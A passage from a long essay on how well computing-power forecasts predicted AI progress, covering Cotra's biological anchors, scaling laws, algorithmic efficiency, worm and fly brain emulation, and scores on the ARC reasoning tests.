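| Forecast | Operations per second | Predicted date | When it arrived | What AI could do then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, lower estimate, best supercomputer | 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 | By 2005 (IBM's Blue Gene/L) | No dramatic breakthrough in general AI, by Bostrom's own account |
| Bostrom, upper estimate, best supercomputer | 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 | 2018 (the American machine Summit) | Beat the best Go players and label photographs, but not hold a wide-ranging conversation |
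| Moravec, home computer | 10¹⁴ | Before 2030 | Roughly 2023 | Converse fluently and pass professional exams, with many gaps |
| Kurzweil, $1,000 computer | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 | Not by 2023 | The same |

Moravec's row has to be converted because he counted instructions, while manufacturers now count floating-point operations (FLOP). Grace (2015) converts his estimate for the brain to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost about $1,600 in 2023, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second in standard precision. Moravec was therefore about right on hardware, and Kurzweil was too optimistic by a factor of more than 200 at that price. Lower-precision arithmetic would narrow that gap.

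The hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. But a computer that matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, the lower one, existed in 2005, and nobody knew what software would give it human-level intelligence. If Moravec's estimate is right, this refutes the strong form of the superintelligence prediction, but not Bostrom's moderate form.

Bostrom's guess of 2012 for the software looks good, though not for the reason he gave. That year a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of today's AI descends from it. Its makers trained it by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connections to reduce it. Bostrom had written in 1998 that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. He expected researchers to replace it with learning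 rules taken from the brain.

### Cotra's estimate of the cost of training

The early forecasts included the computing needed to run a mind but not the computing needed to produce one. Modern AI systems use far more operations in training than in answering a question. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that training turns computing and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. Some of the computing used in training therefore goes toward finding the missing program.

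In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation, tried to estimate how much computing it would take to train a human-level AI. The obvious starting point is the computing a human brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in thirty years, roughly as many as OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 that year. GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but was nowhere near human level, so either the brain does much more computing than Moravec thought or our training methods use computing less efficiently than the brain does.

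Cotra's main approach was to estimate the computation needed to train a neural network as large as a brain. This is the number of operations per second, multiplied by the number of training examples and the length of time each covers. Yudkowsky cites figures from her report of 10¹⁶ operations per second and 10¹³ rounds of training. If each example covers one second, training takes 10²⁹ operations. If the system has to act for a year before it learns whether it did well, as someone running a business might, training takes about 3 × 10³⁶ operations.

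She didn't know which length was right, so she combined several possibilities. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reports that she gave short, medium and long examples weights of 15%, 30% and 20%. Most of the remaining weight went to three other biological comparisons: the computing a person does while growing up, the information in the human genome, and all the computing that animals' nervous systems did during evolution. She kept 10% for the possibility that all these estimates were too low.

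Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI, describes Cotra's framework as treating computing as a key bottleneck. She projected how much companies would spend, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how fast methods would improve, to find the year when somebody could afford the training. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, she estimated a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She defined this as AI that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, which is not the same as superintelligence. In 2022 she moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

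Those dates are still in the future, but we can already compare Cotra's inputs with what happened. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, does this using "effective compute", the computing in a training run multiplied by the method's efficiency. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold a year, because each year computing grew 3.6-fold and efficiency tripled.

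Effective compute would grow a trillionfold in about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year, or in about 12 years at 10.7-fold a year.

Most of Cotra's error was in her estimate for methods, which she had expected to improve by about 30% a year. She based this mainly on a study in which researchers retrained several image-recognition networks and found that a 2019 design could match AlexNet with 44 times less computing. She lowered the study's rate because she thought progress on such a narrow task was probably faster than progress towards transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

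### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky published his essay before anyone could make this comparison, and he did not think a better estimate would help. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Human-level AI arrives when the available computing reaches the amount required, which falls as knowledge grows. Available computing is easy to graph, but nobody can graph how much is required. We can learn from a brain how much computing evolution's design uses, but engineers with a different design might need far more or far less.

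Yudkowsky compares forecasting human-level AI from computing power to forecasting it from electrical power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in different ways. He claims that they use computation just as differently, and that we fail to notice because we know so little about how either would turn it into intelligence.

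I think the comparison goes a little too far.

More computing power often improves the results of a given method, and a forecaster can measure by how much. But that measurement applies to that method, and an estimate of the brain's computing power adds little to it.

Yudkowsky also tests the idea that better methods only reduce the amount of computing a task needs. If they halve that amount every two or three years, as Cotra assumed, then a team with 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computing as AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion in 2016. He finds this absurd. In 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers, and more computing would not have given them the methods they lacked.

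Defenders of Cotra's approach reply that her estimate works as a rough upper limit. Once people can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably build human-level AI that way or find a cheaper way. The estimate is more useful as a limit of this kind than as a prediction of a particular year. Yudkowsky answers that it assumes brute force would work at all. In 2021 he suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Later systems have gone well beyond GPT-4, but their makers also added new training methods, so their progress doesn't clearly settle whether he was right about the original design.

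Alexander instead replies that methods have not gone through the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky expected, and that progress has been smooth enough to measure. When the analyst John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of Cotra's model, the forecast date moved to 2030. This counts against the view that such models are worthless. But the original forecast went wrong because of its input for the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky said nobody knew how to graph.

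### The best case for computing power

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a strong case for computing power in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use more computing power then overtake those programs. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs built around human understanding of the game. Sutton described the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because researchers' insights mattered less than they had hoped.

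Moravec had already described something like a natural experiment on how computing power affects AI. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but falling budgets kept most AI researchers on machines that performed about a million instructions per second, and their field made little progress. Chess was an exception, because manufacturers lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily for forty years, through what Moravec calls a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves they could examine.

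This is good evidence that a lack of computing held AI back, but weaker evidence that computing was all AI lacked, because search works better for chess than for most tasks. Somebody also has to first find the kind of method Sutton recommends, one that keeps improving as it gets more computing.

Yudkowsky gives an example from 2007, when programmers were competing for a million-dollar prize to predict how Netflix customers would rate films. The leading entry averaged the answers of 107 separate models. A programmer today might ask why the team didn't train one much larger model instead. At the time, nobody knew a standard way to improve predictions by putting far more computing into one model.

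Many people who expect superintelligence accept this limit. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares grant that more hardware may not always produce smarter AI, though they add that it sometimes has in the last decade.

### What a scaling law predicts

Neural networks turned out to be a method of the kind Sutton recommends, and researchers could measure how much they gained from growing. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of data it learns from. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential ones for language models in 2020. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected their advice. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained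 them on, and should increase both in about the same proportion. Hoffmann's team fitted this formula:

error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The error measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It stays above 1.69 however large N and D become, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.

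DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, the formula gives an error of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Making both the model and the training text ten times larger takes a hundred times as much computing and lowers the error to 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. This halves the part of the error above the floor of 1.69. The typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%.

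The constants are less certain than they look. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula to data they had recovered from the DeepMind paper and estimated the floor at about 1.82. Their fit still showed that steady gains require more and more computing.

A developer can use such a law to predict a large model's error before training it. But the law doesn't predict which abilities come with the lower error, such as whether a model with an error of 1.81 can debug a program or plan an experiment that the model with an error of 1.94 could not. Forecasting human-level AI also requires a theory of how much prediction error a system with human abilities would have, and nobody has a well-tested one. The law's constants also apply to one family of designs and one kind of training text, so a new method can change them.

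### Separating hardware from method

To compare the two causes, researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls compute efficiency gains. If a new method reaches the same score as an older one with a third of the computing, the gain is threefold.

Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the training compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates in which the computing required halves every six to eight months, a gain of about three to four times a year. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates a gain of 16 to 60 times a year for models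 released between 2023 and 2025.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The higher one includes improvements to the training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. It also counts reductions in the computing power a later model needs to match an earlier one. Matching an earlier model can be easier than reaching that level first, because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers.

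The share of progress attributed to computing depends heavily on the estimate of how fast methods improve. Suppose that in a year training compute grows 3.6-fold and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 10.8-fold. Since the two factors multiply, we can compare them by counting doublings. The growth in computing is about 1.85 doublings and the improvement in methods is about 1.58, so computing accounts for 54% of the gain. If methods improve 16-fold, which is four doublings, computing accounts for 32%. If they improve 60-fold, it accounts for 24%.

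The division is less clean than even these percentages suggest. In a second 2025 paper, Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued that some improvements save more computing the larger the training run is. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, may have a modest advantage over older designs in a small run and a huge one in a large run. If so, its contribution depends on having enough computing power, and that computing power would have achieved much less without it.

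Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with several of these improvements, including a refinement of "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network works on each token. In 2021, Yudkowsky gave mixture of experts as an example of a technique that might reduce the computing power needed, though he said he did not expect it to succeed. He was wrong about the technique, but its success supports his broader point that better methods keep lowering the computing power required.

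An experiment could do more to separate the effects of computing power and new methods. Researchers could train one model with 2020 methods and today's computing power, and another with today's methods and the computing power used for GPT-3. If the first came close to today's best systems and the second stayed near GPT-3, computing power would be the main cause of the progress since 2020. The opposite result would favour new methods. If both models fell far short of today's best systems, the progress came from the combination, and assigning each cause a share would make little sense. The first model would be extremely expensive to train, and few companies would spend that much on an outdated design.

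The nearest thing to such a test at the frontier is OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, yet GPT-5 did better on most tests of reasoning and programming. If so, extra training compute can't explain that improvement. OpenAI had put more effort into training the model to reason through problems after it had learned to predict text. However, a fair comparison would also have to count the extra computing GPT-5 can spend on each answer and the large amount OpenAI's researchers needed for the experiments that led to the new methods.

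## Simulating a worm and a fly: what was missing when computing power was not

Anyone who could copy a brain would get its program too, without waiting for better training methods. Nobody can try this with a human brain yet, but researchers have tried it with small animals. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a map of their connections in 1986. If computing power and a wiring diagram were enough for brain emulation, somebody should have emulated the worm long ago.

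### The computing a worm needs

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The lower figures treat the neuron as a single point, and the higher ones divide it into five compartments. For 302 neurons this gives:

302 × 0.3 million ≈ 91 million FLOP per second

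302 × 4 million ≈ 1.2 billion FLOP per second

The simulation needs 4.5 to 9 megabytes of memory. Home computers reached a billion operations per second around 2000. The RTX 4090, the graphics card that roughly met Moravec's forecast, could run the more demanding version about 66,000 times over.

Most worm neurons pass on smoothly varying voltages instead of sharp pulses like those of mouse neurons, so a realistic model might need much more detail. Even if each neuron took a thousand times as much computing, the same card could run more than sixty worms at once.

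### What the wiring diagram leaves out

White's project took about fifteen years. The team's computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, wasn't powerful enough for the job, so they traced neurons by hand through printed micrographs with coloured pens. A lack of computing power did hold back work on the worm at this stage, by slowing the measurements.

The finished map listed about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 connections to muscles, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly from one cell to the next. It did not record how a signal affects the cell that receives it. Suppose a neuron that senses touch connects to one that makes the worm reverse. The map shows the same connection whether it is excitatory, so that a touch makes the worm back away, or inhibitory, so that a touch stops it from backing away.

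Biologists can often guess whether a connection excites or inhibits from the chemicals a neuron makes, but the guess may be wrong. The worm's AFD neuron has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, yet it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule. Neuropeptides can also drift through tissue and affect neurons that have no synapse with the sender. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of this "wireless" network, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation includes it.

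A simulation also requires data on how each neuron turns its input into output. To measure this directly, an experimenter has to cut open an immobilised worm and attach an electrode to one cell, or at most a few.

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, ran into these gaps. It aimed to simulate the whole animal, from the ion channels in its cells (pores that let charged atoms through) to its behaviour. Recordings existed for only a few of those channels, so the modellers based the rest on other species. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the simulated worm can crawl, but signals travel only from its nervous system to its body, so it cannot react to what it touches or smells. Finding food and learning remain goals.

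### Measuring the signals

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how activity spreads through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons glow when active and can be activated with light. They held each worm still, activated one neuron for a fraction of a second, watched the others for up to half a minute, and then moved on to the next. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the pairs in the head.

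They then built a model from the wiring diagram, with signs estimated from gene activity, and stimulated the same neurons in it. Pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly in real worms. Across all pairs, however, the model's predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. Their R² was below zero, on a scale where that guess scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1.

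Randi and colleagues next used a computer to find the signs and strengths that best fitted the measurements, without adding connections. The match improved but stayed poor. The match was also somewhat better in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides in the usual way, which suggests that signals outside the synapses caused part of the mismatch. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second.

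Wrong signs and strengths therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model's simplified equations may be another cause, and the same pair of neurons often responded differently from one trial to the next, presumably because the worm's internal state had changed.

A later model, BAAIWorm (2024), connects 136 detailed neurons to a body with 96 muscles and feeds sensory information back to the neurons. It zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. But the team had electrical recordings to check against for only five neurons, and a computer adjusted the connection strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

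More computing power makes this kind of search faster, but many different settings can fit the same recordings. Suppose neuron A drives B, B drives C, and each connection multiplies the signal. If C's response is six times A's, the two connection strengths could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6. No amount of computing can determine which from recordings of A and C alone, but an experimenter can find out by stimulating B and measuring C's response.

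Zanichelli and colleagues also report an attempt to do without biological detail. Researchers trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's neural activity about 20 steps ahead, in steps of about 0.7 seconds each. Predicting 180 steps ahead would require roughly 30 times as much data, from about 8,400 worms.

### A model of the whole fly brain

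The fruit fly has a far larger brain than the worm, and models of it have done better. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. At the survey's higher figure per neuron, simulating that brain takes about 5.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, less than 1% of what the RTX 4090 can do.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a very simple model on this wiring. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives while the total slowly leaks away, and it fires when its voltage rises from a resting level of −52 millivolts to −45. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, which is the same for every connection and was the only number they were free to adjust. The model treats all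 neurons as identical apart from their connections and predicted neurotransmitters, and it leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides and internal states such as hunger.

When researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 runs. This is good evidence that the fly's particular wiring produced the result.

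They also tested the model against living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time and recording which ones made the fly extend its proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would do so, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would not, 4 did. Its predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. However, only 14 types caused extension, so predicting no extension for every type would have been correct for 87%.

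The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test. Without the 106 types, it was right 84% of the time, which is a better guide to its accuracy. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that they would discourage feeding, and experiments confirmed it.

Some of the fly model's failures follow from what it leaves out. Activating a neuron type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, probably because Phantom silences a second neuron that had been holding back a third. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so the second neuron isn't holding anything back and silencing it has no effect.

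The fly model's success doesn't contradict the worm result. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in every pair of neurons they could measure, while Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about the well-studied feeding and grooming circuits. Shiu's team expected their model to do badly wherever much of the signalling happens outside synapses, and cited the worm atlas as a reason.

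### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its antennae and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reported that the underlying model predicted the simulated fly's movements with 95% accuracy. That figure probably comes from the test of 106 neuron types, which involved real flies and no simulated body.

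Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. Virtual sugar or dust activates sensory neurons in Shiu's model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. A program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and translates it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate a fly's movements, carry out these instructions. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. Activity in the visual system is "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on what the fly does. Eon Systems warns against taking the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

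In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the brain could have been replaced by a short script that tells the fly to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would have looked much the same. Eon could test whether the brain's wiring matters by shuffling it, as Shiu and colleagues did with the brain model alone, and checking if the virtual fly still behaves normally.

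Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd model, The Transmitter reported in *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. *The digital sphinx* connects a network based on the worm's wiring to a fly's body through trainable networks. After training, the fly walked, even though worms have no legs. So a realistic walk isn't evidence that the simulated brain works like a fly's. However, the team hadn't tried a random network in place of the worm's, and a reviewer noted that the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm. The team's training method also differed from Eon's.

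These results fall short of emulation as the survey defines it. Under its definitions, a simulation only has to match an animal's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, rated published brain models on ten aspects of realism and found none that scored highly on all of them.

A newer wiring diagram, of a male fly, includes the nerve cord, and hobbyists soon connected the diagram to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said it had overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. In some projects, a flexible program trained on top of the wiring produces most of the behavior.

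### Missing data and simulated people

Most of what the worm and fly models lack is ordinary experimental data. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons to measure the input and output of every one, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. Nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs, but researchers can find out by adding them one at a time and checking whether the predictions improve.

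The data for a human brain would be much harder to get. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 for a larval zebrafish. At that price, mapping 10¹¹ neurons would cost $10 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The map would also lack recordings of activity, because physical limits make it extremely difficult to record from every neuron in a living mammal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest working out in small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then applying the findings to scans of larger brains. Findings from the worm may not apply well to other animals, since its neurons are unusual.

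This affects Bostrom's assumption that copying a brain's computation down to the synapses is enough for experience. The copy has to include the synapses' signs and strengths, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. If human brains, like the worm's, also use signals that bypass synapses, the copy has to include those too. Bostrom's wording allows for this, because a neuropeptide that changes how a neuron fires is part of the brain's computational activity. The extra signals would somewhat raise his estimate of the operations a brain needs, but they would add far more to what researchers have to measure.

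Simulators who don't need to copy particular people could invent brains from general knowledge of how human brains develop and vary. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, and both still behave like worms, so many different wirings work. But most random wirings don't, as the shuffled fly brains showed. The simulators would need rules for producing working brains, perhaps by simulating an embryo's growth, and would have to learn those rules from real brains. A posthuman civilisation would have had plenty of human brains to study.

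### Can a superintelligence simulate instead of measuring?

*Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, an essay by the journalist Timothy Lee in Understanding AI, makes a similar argument about superintelligence. Programs became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against themselves. Winning a simulated board game is the same as winning the real one, because the game consists entirely of its rules, but landing a simulated rocket is a different and probably easier problem than landing a real one.

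Engineers have to know which details matter to make the simulated rocket realistic. For example, fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course. Engineers who know this can add sloshing to the simulator, but they can also just design a better tank. If they don't know it, they will probably leave sloshing out, and the program will never learn to deal with it. Lee also imagines a government using AI to plan an invasion. However much computing power the AI has, it cannot work out from first principles how many troops the other side has or how good their morale is.

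Isaac King, one of Lee's readers, objected that the real world follows fairly simple physical laws, so a computer could simulate it and train on the results. Lee agrees that this works for some tasks. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the skill carried over to a real hand. But knowing the laws of physics isn't enough to know the present state of the world. The laws that govern a worm's neurons are well understood, but researchers can't work out from them alone how strongly AFD excites AIY.

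A better reply is that a superintelligence would need measurements but might use them better than people do. Human experts depend on measurements too, and Bostrom's definition only requires a system to outdo them. A superintelligence could notice patterns in existing data that people had missed, choose more informative experiments, and run many of them at once. If recording from each of those 8,400 worms took 16 minutes, one microscope would need 2,240 hours, but a hundred microscopes would need less than a day. Some experiments can't be shortened this way. To learn how a drug affects people after ten years, someone has to wait ten years, unless earlier signs turn out to predict the result. Lee's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that an AI could quickly get far ahead of people by thinking alone, but less reason to doubt that superintelligence is possible.

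### What a working emulation would prove

A convincing worm emulation would have to predict behaviour its makers hadn't used to build it, such as how the worm reacts to an unfamiliar smell or what it does after a laser destroys one of its neurons. Passing many such tests would show that the emulation includes enough detail to produce the worm's behaviour, and that a standard computer can reproduce that behaviour closely. This would be evidence for the physical Church-Turing thesis in one small animal, but it wouldn't show that the same level of detail is enough for a human.

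We would learn little from a failed emulation today, because so many measurements are missing. A failure would be more informative if researchers had measured everything they could think of. Even then, they would have to rule out ordinary mechanisms they had overlooked before blaming a process that no computer can carry out.

Neither result would show whether the emulation feels anything. Andregg said nobody knows what his virtual fly experiences, while Mineault says virtual fly brains are not conscious.

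## The ARC tests: what raised the scores

Researchers who build AI without copying a brain have to find the right program themselves, so they need to know which abilities their systems lack. ARC, a test introduced in 2019, measures one such ability, learning a new rule from a few examples. Language models scored close to zero on it for years, even as they grew enormously, and then improved very fast. That history is good evidence about what more computing power can and can't do by itself.

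### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by writing their own knowledge into the program or by giving it unlimited practice. He imagines a program that stores a good move for every situation in its practice data. In a new situation, it uses the move stored for the most similar one. With enough practice data, the program could master any video game, but the stored moves would not help it play a different game.

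OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 came fairly close to this. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions within days found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula, much simplified, is:

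intelligence = average over tasks of (difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience))

The average covers tasks on which the system reaches a set level of skill. If two players with the same prior knowledge reach that level in an unfamiliar game, one after ten hours and the other after a thousand, the faster learner is more intelligent.

Chollet's formula doesn't include computing, though he mentions that computational efficiency could be added. His main definition therefore doesn't penalize a system for trying a million ideas to solve a new puzzle. He objects to using data and built-in knowledge to gain skill, and this objection applies to computing mainly when developers use it to train systems on more data.

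His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), has 400 training puzzles and 600 evaluation puzzles, 200 of them private. One training puzzle shows 3 × 3 grids that are black except for one grey square in each row. In the matching output grid, a row is red if its grey square was on the left, yellow if it was in the middle and green if it was on the right. The solver sees a few such pairs, with no explanation, and then a new input. If its grey squares are in the middle, on the left and in the middle, the solver has to colour the rows yellow, red and yellow. Every puzzle has a different rule, and all of them assume only basic knowledge of objects, counting, shapes and goals.

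A machine that could never learn this way would be poor at research, which often means working out rules that nobody knows yet. This limit would block superintelligence unless it were built by copying a brain. Simulated people would still be possible, since a copied brain would learn as the original did.

### The record

In 2024 Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize foundation, which runs competitions on the puzzles and has released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) has the same format as the original, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal.

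| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% | |
| 2020 | Best competition entry, a program search without a language model | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | about 5% | |
| December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | about $4,500 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Late 2025 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |
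| February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.4% | |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | $26,098 for the whole set |

An ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, so Astra's score of 62.7% doesn't mean that it finished 62.7% of the games.

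Human scores depend on how they are measured. In a large study called H-ARC, people solved about 76% of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and 64% of the public evaluation puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. It tested ARC-AGI-3 on about 500 members of the public, and according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve every game. That doesn't mean each person can solve them all, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. The testers' basic pay was about $13 per game attempted.

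Costs fell quickly too. A year after the o3 preview, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher at about 1/390 of the cost, and hardware doesn't get 390 times cheaper in a year. But the comparison overstates the improvement, because the o3 run was very wasteful. The same preview had already scored 75.7% with 1/172 of the computing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC results, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

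### What changed in late 2024

Making models larger was not enough to get high scores. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out, scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5 scored about 66%, though it probably took less computing power to train.

The main new method was reinforcement learning on reasoning. A model that has already learned to predict text writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a sum or a piece of code. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. Models trained this way also write much longer reasoning before they answer.

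Two DeepSeek models from around the start of 2025 come close to separating the effect of this method from the effect of model size. V3 scored about 7% on ARC-AGI-1. R1-Zero, made by applying reinforcement learning to the same base model, scored about 14%. DeepSeek later said that all the extra training behind its R1 models cost about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the base model. So a comparatively small amount of computing, used in a new way, doubled the score. However, R1-Zero also used more computing on each answer, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from that.

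The o3 preview shows the effect of computing at answer time more clearly, since only the number of attempts changed. Multiplying the computing by 172 raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%, or about 1.6 percentage points per doubling. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains from longer reasoning typically level off.

Search also raised the scores. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This raised the model's score from about 5%, when asked directly, to about 43% on hidden puzzles. The method needed thousands of times more computing per puzzle, which helped only because Greenblatt had a way to recognise a good program. For the grey-square puzzle, a program that colours every row red fails on the first example and is discarded.

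Some systems do fairly well with very little computing. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that preserves the two-dimensional layout of the grids and learned only from ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. That is well under a thousandth of the computing that trained GPT-3, which scored zero. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle.

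The systems' makers reported both results themselves, and both fit Chollet's warning about built-in knowledge. Cognizant's network scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so its success probably came largely from a design that suited the first set of puzzles.

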